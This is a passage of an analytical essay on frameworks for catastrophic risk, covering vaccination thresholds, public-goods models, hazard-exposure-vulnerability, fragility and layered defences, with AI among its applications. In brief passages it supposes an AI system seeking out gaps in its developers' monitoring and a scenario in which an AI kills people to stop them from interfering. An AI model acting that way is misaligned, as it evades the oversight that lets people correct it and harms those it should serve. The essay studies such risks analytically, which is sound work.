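Once R exceeds 5, protection that works 80% of the time can't stop the spread even if everybody adopts it. Measles requires high coverage even with a very good vaccine. For a vaccine that is 95% effective, *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* puts the necessary two-dose coverage at about 88% if R is 6 and close to 100% if R is 19.

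Small differences in adoption matter most near the threshold. With R of 3 and 80% effectiveness, as before, each case infects 1.08 others at 80% coverage, so an outbreak can keep growing. At 85% coverage each case infects 0.96 others, and one imported case leads to an average of 25 cases, including itself, before the chain ends. At 95% coverage the average is about four. A household's decision to get vaccinated therefore protects its neighbors more in places where coverage is near the threshold.

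A 1923 experiment by Topley and Wilson, described in *Global control of COVID-19*, showed that immunity in some individuals can protect others who lack it. They exposed cages of mice to a bacterium. About 97% died in cages where none were immunized, compared with 33% where all were. In cages where a third were immunized, 57% died, rather than the 76% or so expected if immunity had helped only the animals that had it.

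The threshold formula depends on several assumptions:

- Anyone is equally likely to infect anyone else.
- Nobody is immune at the start.
- The people who adopt protection are scattered at random.
- Protection prevents people from passing on the infection and doesn't wear off.
- People don't change how often they meet.

*Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* notes that such thresholds come from simple models, such as those that divide people only into susceptible, infected and recovered. More detailed models give different answers. For R of 2 and a vaccine that works 90% of the time, the formula gives a threshold of 56%. In simulations of COVID-19, *Comparing the impact of vaccination strategies on the spread of COVID-19* found a threshold of 61% if people were vaccinated at random, 48% if households were targeted, and 89% if the oldest went first. So who adopts protection can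 matter as much as how many people do. A deliberate attacker can exploit this by releasing a pathogen where coverage is low, or can choose one that the protection doesn't stop.

### Who underinvests?

In Varian's model, people pay for each unit of effort they put into a shared system and gain some value if it works. They add effort until another unit would cost them more than they would personally gain from it.

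Suppose that 100 users of a network will each lose $1,000 if it fails, and that a unit of effort to protect it costs $100. With no effort the network is certain to fail, and each unit cuts the chance of failure by about 63%, so X units leave a chance of e^(−X). A user acting alone stops adding effort when the chance of failure has fallen to $100/$1,000, or 10%.

Under total effort, this takes about $230 from all the users together. Another $460 would cut the chance of failure to 0.1% and save the group $9,900 in expected losses, but nobody will pay it because each user's share of the saving is only $99. If some users gain more from protection than others, relative to what it costs them, Varian finds that the user with the highest ratio of gain to cost supplies all of it and the rest contribute nothing. This may be inefficient, since another user might be able to supply it more cheaply.

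Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free ride, because a user who does less also reduces his own protection. If all 100 users are alike, each spends $230, and the chance of failure is again 10%. This time it is also the best result for the group, because all 100 would have to spend more to improve it. Problems arise when users differ. Someone who would lose only $200 stops at a 50% chance of failure, and then nobody else has a reason to do more. If he matched the others' original $230, he would be $81 worse off, but each of the other 99 would gain about $240, so they could easily afford to pay him to do it.

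Weakest-link defense also requires confidence in other people, because if everyone expects the others to do nothing, each may as well do nothing too. Varian thinks people will probably settle on the best of the possible outcomes, especially if they can watch and match each other. But Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best outcome is inefficient when people don't know one another's costs. When costs vary, adding people tends to make a system more reliable under total effort, because one of them may be able to supply protection very cheaply. It tends to make the system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because one of them may find protection very expensive.

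People are most tempted to wait for somebody else under the best-shot rule. Hirshleifer concluded that underinvestment is worst under this rule, less severe under total effort, and mildest under weakest link. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported this. In Varian's model, best shot and total effort give the same result only because each extra unit of effort burdens a person as much as the last, so one person does all the work under either rule.

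### Barrett's global public goods

No authority can tax countries that free ride on global public goods the way governments can tax free riders at home. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by what countries must do to supply them. The table is adapted from the version that AI Impacts (2016) reproduces.

| Type | Supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement difficult? |
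| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Asteroid defense, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons, not testing them | Yes |
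| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers, measurement of time | No |

The first three are Hirshleifer's rules applied to states. A country is likely to make a single best effort when it would gain more than the whole cost. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives the example of polio vaccines, which the United States developed for its own benefit but are now used around the world. Vaccines for tropical diseases attract less investment because no rich country would gain enough. In 2000, only 10% of the world's health research money went to the diseases that made up 90% of the burden on the poorest people.

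Mutual restraint differs from Hirshleifer's rules because the benefit comes from what countries refrain from doing. A family can add to a city's protection by getting vaccinated, but it can't supply any part of a nuclear test ban. Such a ban resembles central control, although each government has to restrain itself.

Barrett's types fit particular tasks, such as inventing a vaccine or securing a laboratory, better than they fit "pandemics" as a whole, so two assessors could easily put the same danger in different classes. The version of Barrett's table that AI Impacts reproduces lists stopping an outbreak at its source as a single best effort, but preventing new diseases from emerging as a weakest-link problem. The 2006 chapter also classifies defense against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Barrett expects countries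 to respond by spending too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) complains that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far by applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. It is not obvious that people everywhere would benefit from these bans, or even want them. This is a problem for mutual restraint in particular, since Barrett's examples include bans on biotechnology research. Calling such a ban a public good assumes that the research is not worth its risks.

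### Standards, subsidies, liability and default settings

Underinvestment in defense doesn't by itself justify restricting a dangerous technology. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) lists several ways to change people's incentives to protect themselves and one another. An authority can dictate how much they invest, reward or penalize them according to whether their defenses hold, or subsidize their efforts. These measures are enough only if the available protection works well enough. If each infected person would otherwise infect 10 others and a vaccine works 80% of the time, even a full subsidy won't stop the spread.

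When security depends on the total effort of all parties, liability works well if one party can reduce the risk most cheaply. Varian shows that a fine equal to everyone else's losses would then lead that party to put in the right amount of effort. For a flaw in widely used software, that party could well be the company that wrote the program.

In the weakest-link case, where everybody's effort is needed, the same rule fails if the fine goes to the victims, because people who expect full compensation have no reason to protect themselves. Varian's solution is to set a standard of due care and make only those who fall short of it pay. With a standard, people also know how much effort to expect from others. But liability of either kind is a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds anything the careless party could pay. No laboratory could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so inspecting laboratories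 beforehand would probably do more good.

The smallpox vaccination campaign is the best evidence that countries can solve a weakest-link problem without restricting a technology. Smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, eradication cost about $100 million more over roughly ten years than continuing to control the disease, and has benefited the world by about $1.35 billion a year. Eradication prevented deaths in poor countries and let rich countries stop vaccinating, so rich countries had good reason to help any poor country that couldn't afford to eliminate the disease. The incentive to eliminate smallpox also grew as more countries did so, because the last one would secure the whole benefit of eradication for itself.

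Even with these advantages, the program nearly failed. It also had an easier task than defense against an attacker, who can target the least protected country. Once smallpox was gone, countries could stop paying for protection against it, but they have to guard against a deliberate release indefinitely.

Default settings help when people neglect protection through inattention. The World Health Organization's health regulations, for example, bind every member state that doesn't explicitly reject them. This default secured wide participation but little action. The rules in force during the SARS outbreak required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Automatic software updates are a more effective default because owners have to make an effort to stay unprotected. They should work less well for the hospitals and factories that Lohn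 describes, which deliberately delay updates and need money or spare equipment more than a better default.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out and compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. As a result, countries are eliminating almost 100 harmful chemicals. Anomaly adds that these chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes, whereas greenhouse gases did not, which helps explain why the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did so much worse. The Montreal Protocol's success also doesn't show that incentives can replace control, because the treaty itself phases out dangerous products.

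Incentives to protect oneself are less likely to produce mutual restraint, because restraint requires people to give up an advantage. Still, mutual restraint sometimes holds without an enforcer. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when it would have helped militarily. AI Impacts, following Barrett, attributes this to a taboo that would damage any violator's reputation. Such a taboo can restrain governments that care about their reputations, but it would do little to restrain the apocalyptic residual. Stopping them would require denying them the weapon or protecting their targets in advance.

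## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Defenders can make attacks rarer by denying attackers a weapon, or less damaging by protecting the targets. Disaster researchers separate these effects by dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. When an earthquake strikes a city, the shaking is the hazard, the people and buildings there are exposed to it, and badly built walls make them vulnerable. A government can't prevent the earthquake, but it can reduce exposure by keeping people from building on the fault line, and vulnerability by requiring stronger walls.

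### Definitions and the product

The standard vocabulary comes from a working group of governments, whose report the UN General Assembly adopted in February 2017. The United Nations defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other tangible assets in areas a hazard can strike. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people and assets more susceptible to harm. Coping capacity is the ability to manage a disaster with available skills and resources.

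The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines these terms a little differently. Its *Annex I Glossary* limits hazards to physical events and trends, but counts livelihoods, ecosystems and cultural assets among the things exposed. It also treats a lack of capacity to cope as part of vulnerability. Neither set of definitions fits every AI-enabled threat, because a false story that spreads online is hardly a physical event and public trust is not a tangible asset.

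A common shorthand multiplies the terms:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Some versions also divide by coping capacity:

risk = (hazard × exposure × vulnerability) / coping capacity

Someone who uses the IPCC's definition of vulnerability should leave out the division, because it would count coping capacity twice.

The official definitions of risk don't require multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in *Disaster risk* (2017), calls risk "a function of" hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and notes that losses are often difficult to quantify. Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020), in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, guidance for the panel's authors, write that risk results from "dynamic interactions" between the three terms and need not be expressed as a number. The product is mainly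 useful for deciding where to intervene, because it shows that risk disappears if any term is zero and that a defender who can't change one term may be able to change another.

### A hospital under attack

Suppose a hospital faces 100 serious attempts a year to break into its computers. Of these, 40% reach an exposed system, and 20% of those cause a failure. The hospital should then expect 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 failures a year.

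| Change | Attempts | Share reaching an exposed system | Share of those causing failure | Failures a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 40% | 20% | 8 |
| Half as many attempts | 50 | 40% | 20% | 4 |
| Half the exposure | 100 | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Half the vulnerability | 100 | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| All three halved | 50 | 20% | 10% | 1 |

If risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, halving any one of them halves the risk, so the choice of which to reduce depends on what each change costs and who can make it. A hospital at risk of cyberattack can lower its exposure by disconnecting equipment that doesn't need the internet, or lower its vulnerability by installing updates. It has little control over the hazard, here the number of attempted attacks, which depends more on the police and on how easily criminals get their tools.

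Coping capacity affects how much harm a failure does. If a hospital has eight failures a year and each shuts down patient records for two days, it loses 16 days of access to them. Paper forms and practiced recovery might reduce each shutdown to one day, which would cut the total to eight days even with the same number of failures.

In practice, the hospital would be guessing at most of these numbers. If each of the three terms could be half or double its estimated value, the expected number of failures could be anywhere from 1 to 64. Assessors may also disagree about which term a weakness belongs to. One might count an old computer with a guessable password as exposed, because anyone can log in, while another counts it as vulnerable, because it has poor protection. They could then recommend different repairs even if they agreed on the estimate of eight failures.

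### Hazards that choose their targets

An attacker may well look for the weakest system, whereas where an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on how weak a city's walls are. Suppose the hospital has ten systems, four of which are exposed. The exposure figure of 40% is right if attackers pick systems at random. If they can scan the network and find the exposed ones, all 100 attempts will reach an exposed system, and the hospital will have 20 failures a year instead of the 8 predicted by multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

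Redirection also changes how much a defense helps. If the hospital disconnects two of the four exposed systems, the product falls from eight failures to four, but attackers who can find the remaining two systems will still cause 20. Disconnecting systems doesn't help against these attackers until none are exposed, unless the remaining systems are harder to break into than the disconnected ones.

Averaging vulnerability leads to a similar mistake. Suppose an attempt on each of the four exposed systems succeeds with a probability of 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The average is 20%, as before, but attackers who know which system is weakest will direct all 100 of the year's attempts at it and cause 60 failures. Halving the vulnerability of the other three systems wouldn't change that, but reducing the weakest system's to 10% would cut the failures to ten a year.

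Attackers may also switch targets. Suppose a second hospital starts out identical to the first, and the two expect 16 failures between them. If the first halves its exposure, the product gives a new total of 12. But if 60 of the attempts on the first hospital move to the second, the first will have 1.6 failures and the second 12.8, for a total of 14.4. The pair is then less safe than the product implies, although the first hospital is safer. If those 60 attempts were abandoned instead, the total would be only 9.6, so the product can also understate the benefit of a defense.

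The obvious objection to the scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability is that its designers had floods and earthquakes in mind. Official documents partly support this. The United Nations leaves armed conflict out of its definition of human-induced hazards. Reisinger and colleagues advise that the three terms don't generally apply to risks from climate policy, where the climate may play no direct part. The scheme has since widened. UNDRR revised its list of hazards in 2025 with contributors from more than 150 organizations, and the 281 entries now include cyber threats.

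The objection applies more to multiplying fixed numbers than to the three ideas themselves. Reisinger and colleagues state that hazard, exposure and vulnerability can each change through human decisions, and the IPCC's latest assessment puts new emphasis on how responses to a risk alter all three. An assessor can account for attackers by re-estimating how many attacks to expect, and on which targets, after every change in the defenses. How much this matters depends on what attackers know and how easily they can switch targets. A criminal who scans thousands of networks can switch with almost no effort. The states behind Stuxnet had spent years and a great deal of money on one country's centrifuges and could not simply attack something else, so fixed numbers would have been less misleading for Iran. AI probably makes the product of the three numbers less reliable, because it speeds up studying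 targets.

### From disasters to global catastrophes

Early researchers on global catastrophes often treated the hazard as the whole risk, discussing "the risk of an asteroid impact" without asking how society would respond to one. Liu, Lauta and Maas criticized this habit in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that focusing on spectacular hazards unnecessarily narrows the range of policies people consider, since weaknesses in technology and social institutions can turn a lesser shock into a catastrophe.

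*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) classifies a catastrophe by which critical systems it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why prevention or mitigation fails. Critical systems are those that people need to survive, such as food production. A volcanic eruption and an engineered crop disease are very different hazards, but both could destroy harvests, so the same stored food would help against either. Classifying by spread adds information missing from the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which includes the share of systems a hazard reaches but not how it reaches them.

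In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) try to connect this work to research on failures that cascade through complex systems. They describe catastrophes as the result of hazards meeting vulnerabilities, and add two ideas. Amplification is the process by which a shock causes far more harm than its direct impact, as when one container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost billions of dollars in trade. Latent risk arises from present conditions but becomes active only in some future state of the world, such as the aftermath of another catastrophe.

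Exposure nearly disappears as a separate term in this framework. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain that natural disasters are usually local, so who lives nearby matters a great deal, whereas air travel can expose the whole world to an outbreak that began in one town. They count the air network as part of the world's vulnerability. This is sensible for pandemics, but it removes the distinction between exposure and vulnerability, which helps a household or hospital decide whether to avoid a hazard or strengthen its protection against it.

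Arnscheidt and colleagues see three trends making the world more vulnerable: closer connections, less diversity, and dependence on technology that nobody fully understands. Air passenger numbers doubled from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. Connections also help with small shocks, because a region with a bad harvest can buy food from elsewhere. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with a borrowed image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each one is much less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once.

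### Applications to AI

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika brought the decomposition to AI safety in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They sort research by which term it reduces. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, reduces the hazard. Monitoring reduces exposure by detecting dangerous behavior early, and robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand unusual or hostile conditions. The scheme helps a laboratory notice if all its effort goes into one term. But an AI system pursuing its own goals could, like the hospital's attackers, look for whatever its developers weren't monitoring. Halving the gaps in monitoring might not then halve the risk.

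Arnscheidt and colleagues treat AI as both a hazard and a source of vulnerability. The hazard arises within the global system, since a handful of companies are racing to build more powerful models under economic and geopolitical pressure. AI could also make society more vulnerable, for example if farms come to depend on it. They add that AI could lead to catastrophe well before it matches general human abilities, by destabilizing economies and societies or by adding to biological and nuclear risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise covers both the hazard and society's ability to withstand shocks.

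These uses of the scheme are all qualitative. They help people look for neglected defenses, but they don't provide figures for AI like the hospital's 40% and 20%.

### The fragile world hypothesis

In Bostrom's vulnerable world, a particular invention makes devastation likely. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilization could become equally unsafe without such an invention. The danger would come from the accumulation of beneficial, mixed and moderately harmful technologies, which are the white and gray balls in Bostrom's urn metaphor. Manheim's hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

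Manheim's main example is farming. A family farm once needed people to run it, a blacksmith and some draft animals. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If a system needs every one of its n parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, then

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

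If each essential part of a farm has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a farm with three such parts has a 3% chance of failure. With 100 parts, the chance is 63%, even though no part has become less reliable. A farmer who lost a horse could also borrow a neighbor's, whereas a server failure may stop irrigation on all the neighboring farms at the same time.

Manheim makes three assumptions about why fragility would keep growing, and says that if any of them is wrong in the ways he describes, the hypothesis fails:

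- New technology continues to favor efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, such as food, transport or communication.
- Economic growth doesn't produce such abundance that backups become easy to afford.
- At least some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure.

He adds that fragility ends in collapse only if people cannot return to simpler systems, perhaps because they have scrapped the equipment and forgotten the skills. Failures must also be rare enough that systems grow far too complex to maintain or replace before a failure occurs, and the failures must either trigger one another or share a common cause.

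Manheim's argument requires failures to be rare, which leads him to claim that moderate spending on safety can make things worse. People learn from small failures where a system is weak and become willing to pay for repairs. If engineers prevent most of the small failures but leave the underlying weakness, the system keeps growing and the eventual failure is larger. An earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018), calls this a "complexity overhang".

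Competition gives companies little reason to correct the problem. Like the network users in Varian's model, a company that pays for a backup system gets only part of the benefit. Its owners can't lose more than the company itself, however much damage its failure does to others.

There is good evidence that companies overlook common dependencies. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, Manheim recounts, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Research on several industries found that 12 to 13% of companies' direct suppliers relied on the same supplier one step further back. But such shortages are far from a collapse of civilization, and companies that discover a shared supplier can find another. Computer networks are also a partial counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when components fail. Manheim replies that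 designers protect against the faults they expect, and that this resilience may not extend to faults they don't expect.

The word "indefinitely" also makes the hypothesis less alarming than it sounds. Even without any increase in fragility, a constant 0.1% yearly chance of collapse would add up to 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000. Policy today would depend on evidence that the yearly chance is rising, and how fast. Manheim doesn't estimate this, and he thinks the risk is probably not yet critical.

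The hypothesis still adds an important kind of vulnerability to Bostrom's account, one that lies in how technologies depend on one another. An assessor who examined the modern farm's technologies one at a time would find nothing that anyone could use for mass harm, and might approve them all. Preventive policing would not help, because there is no apocalyptic residual to watch. Manheim thinks global governance and restrictions on technological development plausibly would help, but he emphasizes directing research toward technologies that make systems more resilient.

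### Which terms can people change for themselves?

Distributed hardening mostly reduces exposure and vulnerability and increases coping capacity. A hospital can disconnect its equipment, install updates and practice working on paper, all without needing anyone's permission. If many hospitals do so, attacks may become unprofitable and the hazard may fall too, but no single hospital can count on that.

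Central control mainly reduces the hazard, because it restricts dangerous capabilities. But hazard, exposure and vulnerability match up only roughly with different institutions. Voluntary DNA-synthesis screening also reduces a hazard, and governments can reduce the harm from failures by requiring hospitals to keep backups. Anyone using the scheme to decide who should act therefore has to consider specific measures.

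Companies can reduce some of their fragility themselves. A farm can keep manual controls for its irrigation, and a carmaker can store spare parts. But they can't easily discover that their suppliers all depend on one factory, and most of the benefit of preventing a wider collapse goes to others. Making many separate companies more resilient may therefore require standards or subsidies, but not surveillance of individuals.

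If nobody is immune to a new contagious virus, vulnerability starts near its maximum, and a household controls only part of its exposure. Until a vaccine is ready, defenders must rely mainly on preventing the virus's release and reducing exposure, for example by filtering air or separating infected people from healthy ones.

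## Prevention, response and resilience as layers

People can stop an engineered virus before anyone releases it, while it is spreading, or, in the worst case, after it has killed most of humanity but before it reaches the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these defenses prevention, response and resilience. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so they classify every risk by its origin, how it scales up, and how it finally reaches everyone (its endgame).

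### Three labels for each risk

A risk's origin depends on how many people set off the harm and whether they foresaw or intended it. Nobody sets off an asteroid strike, so it counts as a natural risk. Human-caused risks fall into six classes.

| | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few people | Unseen | Accident | Malicious |
| Many people | Latent | Commons | Conflict |

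Asbestos was a latent risk, though on a much smaller scale than extinction, because builders used it widely before people realized that it caused disease. Climate change was also latent for decades, but it looks more like a commons risk now that people know about the damage and still burn fossil fuels. The same technology can therefore go from a latent risk to a commons risk, and the remedy then changes from research into hidden dangers to cooperation between countries.

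Bostrom's four types roughly correspond to the origin label, since both sort risks by who causes the harm and why. His typology has no equivalent of the scaling and endgame labels.

The scaling label describes how damage becomes global. A risk is large if the damage is already global by the time people can first react, as after an asteroid strike. A risk scales by leverage if it grows in a few big steps, often through a system designed to concentrate power. For example, a few people in a nuclear chain of command can start a war that affects billions. A cascading risk grows through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. Cascades usually give people more chances to intervene, although that depends on how fast they grow and how soon people notice them. Leverage gives fewer chances, but blocking even one step can prevent most of the damage.

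There are five endgames:

- **Ubiquity:** the harm is everywhere that people are or could be, like a deadly burst of gamma rays.
- **Vector:** people carry the harm with them, as with a virus that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill.
- **Agency:** a person or a machine deliberately tries to reach everyone.
- **Habitat:** the environment can no longer support people, for instance because dust in the air makes crops fail for years.
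- **Capability:** people survive but permanently lose an ability that they need in the long run. After civilization collapses, they might die out in a later disaster that they could once have averted.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the labels to five scenarios.

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
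| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war, and nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear, and civilization never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An asteroid strike darkens the sky | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| An AI system improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

A nuclear war started by a false alarm and one that results from escalation involve the same weapons but call for different precautions. More reliable warning systems and stored food would help with the first. Diplomacy would do more to prevent the second, whose survivors would need the knowledge and tools to rebuild.

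The AI scenario was "unseen" in 2020 because nobody knew of a machine-learning method that could behave this way. A company that goes ahead after reading the warnings is taking an accident risk. Two assessors could disagree about this label simply because they disagree about what the company's staff believe.

### Multiplying the layers

Let c be the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe in some period, say by 2100. Let g be the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of extinction from that risk is

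p = c × g × e

With invented values of c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.01, p is 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

| Change | c | g | e | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Halve c (cut it by 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.025% |
| Halve g (cut it by 0.25) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.025% |
| Halve e (cut it by 0.005) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.025% |
| Cut g by 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.045% |

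These probabilities multiply, as hazard, exposure and vulnerability do, so halving any one of them halves the risk. Cutting c from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore removes five times as much risk as cutting g from 0.5 to 0.45, because the first cut halves c and the second reduces g by only a tenth. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to compare measures by how many times the available money can halve each probability, rather than by how many percentage points each measure removes.

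This usually means spending on all three layers if the budget is large enough. Suppose the first halving costs $1 billion in prevention, $2 billion in response and $4 billion in resilience, and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the last. Someone with $1 billion should spend it all on prevention. With $17 billion, prevention alone would yield four halvings, leaving $2 billion unspent and reducing the risk to one in 32,000. Spending the full $17 billion on three halvings in prevention, two in response and one in resilience would reduce it to one in 128,000.

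Trying to reduce a factor that is close to one is often a poor use of resources. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, its effects are global almost at once, so there is no smaller disaster to contain and g is close to one. Halving g would require inventing a response that worked about half the time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead reduce c by finding and deflecting asteroids, and reduce e by securing food production.

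This advice depends on why the factor is high. For an asteroid, g is high because of physics, but for a new disease it could be high because nobody has prepared. The first halving of g might then take little effort, so planners need to know the effort required as well as the probability.

### When one layer affects another

The formula is always correct because g and e are defined as conditional probabilities, but the halving rule also assumes that changing one factor doesn't change the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that they haven't modeled interactions between layers. Their example is travel restrictions during a pandemic, which slow the disease but might also delay research on a treatment.

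Prevention can also change which catastrophes remain. Suppose half of the 10% chance of a catastrophe comes from crude viruses, which have a 10% chance of becoming global, and half from sophisticated ones, which have a 90% chance. The average chance of becoming global is still 50%. A measure that stopped every crude virus would halve c, but g would rise to 0.9 because only the sophisticated viruses would be left. If e stayed the same, the risk of extinction would fall by 10% instead of 50%. Measures that mainly stop amateurs could have this weakness.

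One disaster can weaken the defenses against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway at an airport crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport. The congestion meant that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention regional wars as a similar danger, because even without spreading, such wars can damage the international cooperation that many defenses depend on. They don't know whether it is better to spend on such underlying problems or on particular risks.

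They also leave open how to divide money between risks. They suggest giving each risk its own c, g and e, but a planner would still need to know how spending would change each number, and for unprecedented events that is mostly guesswork.

### Harms short of extinction

The layers are equal under the halving rule because extinction is the only outcome it covers. A critic argued online that earlier layers may deserve more money because people need them more often. Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper was only about extinction, and agreed that society as a whole should favor response and especially prevention.

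The same invented probabilities illustrate the objection. Suppose a contained catastrophe kills 1 million people, a global one kills 1 billion, and extinction kills all 8 billion.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05% | 53.6 million |
| Halve c | 0.025% | 26.8 million |
| Halve g | 0.025% | 26.8 million |
| Halve e | 0.025% | 51.8 million |

Halving e prevents only 3% of the expected deaths, because most of them occur in global catastrophes that humanity survives. This calculation counts only people alive today. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent is a reason to give resilience more weight.

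For much smaller harms, the scheme needs a different last factor. Cloned-voice scams will not cause extinction, however many there are, so e is zero, and p is zero whether or not families take precautions. A planner could instead multiply the number of attempts by the share that succeed and the average loss per success, much as in the hospital example. The last layer then means getting the money back, and the endgame label is not useful.

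People can also learn from smaller harms. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that today's minor AI accidents could be an encouraging sign for this reason. He expects such accidents to become routine as companies put AI into already complicated, tightly connected systems. Together, the accidents could cancel out much of AI's economic benefit without any one of them being a catastrophe. Trial and error suits office software, but it would be reckless for engineered viruses because nobody can learn from extinction.

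### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Measures that modify capabilities act on the first two steps, for instance by blocking dangerous answers or releasing a model in stages. Adaptation acts on the later steps, reducing the damage from a given capability that has already spread to a given extent.

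One framework divides adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defense keeps dangerous use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the consequences. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving away passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by hiding its staff's contact details. It can defend itself with training, warnings about suspicious messages and limits on who can open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant misleading documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

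Bernardi and colleagues work through three larger threats in the same way.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defense | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election manipulation | Criminalize interference | Teach voters to recognize fakes, label AI-generated content | Investigate, and in extreme cases rerun the election |
| Cyberterrorism against infrastructure | Cooperate across borders to find and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and fix software flaws | Keep backup power and rapid repair plans |
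| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human oversight and audits | Remove harmful AI systems from critical roles |

The table is a brainstorming aid, and listing a measure in it is not a claim that the measure would work. Some of the measures have precedents. For example, Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections.

Avoidance, defense and modifying capabilities would mostly count as prevention in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme. This puts a law that bans a dangerous model in the same layer as a company's email training. Bernardi and colleagues separate the two, so their scheme is more useful for comparing central control with distributed hardening. Their categories don't match that comparison exactly, because adaptation also includes criminal law and international agreements, which only governments can supply.

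They argue that society will have to rely more on adaptation as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. As the cost of a given capability falls, a government that wants to restrict it has to supervise more developers, including smaller ones and eventually perhaps individuals. Users can also remove some safeguards cheaply, and thieves can steal models.

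The argument is persuasive for any fixed level of ability but weaker for the most advanced models, which few organizations can afford to train. Bernardi and colleagues accept that it may remain feasible to restrict whichever models are currently the most advanced.

### Measuring and funding societal resilience

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and checking whether those responses work. Later writers on "societal resilience" to AI also use the word broadly.

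In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) try to measure the resilience of whole countries. They collect indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity (which helps right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (which reduces risk over the longer term). For biological attacks, these might be the general health of the population, stocks of medicines, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, one indicator of coping capacity is how quickly people install software updates.

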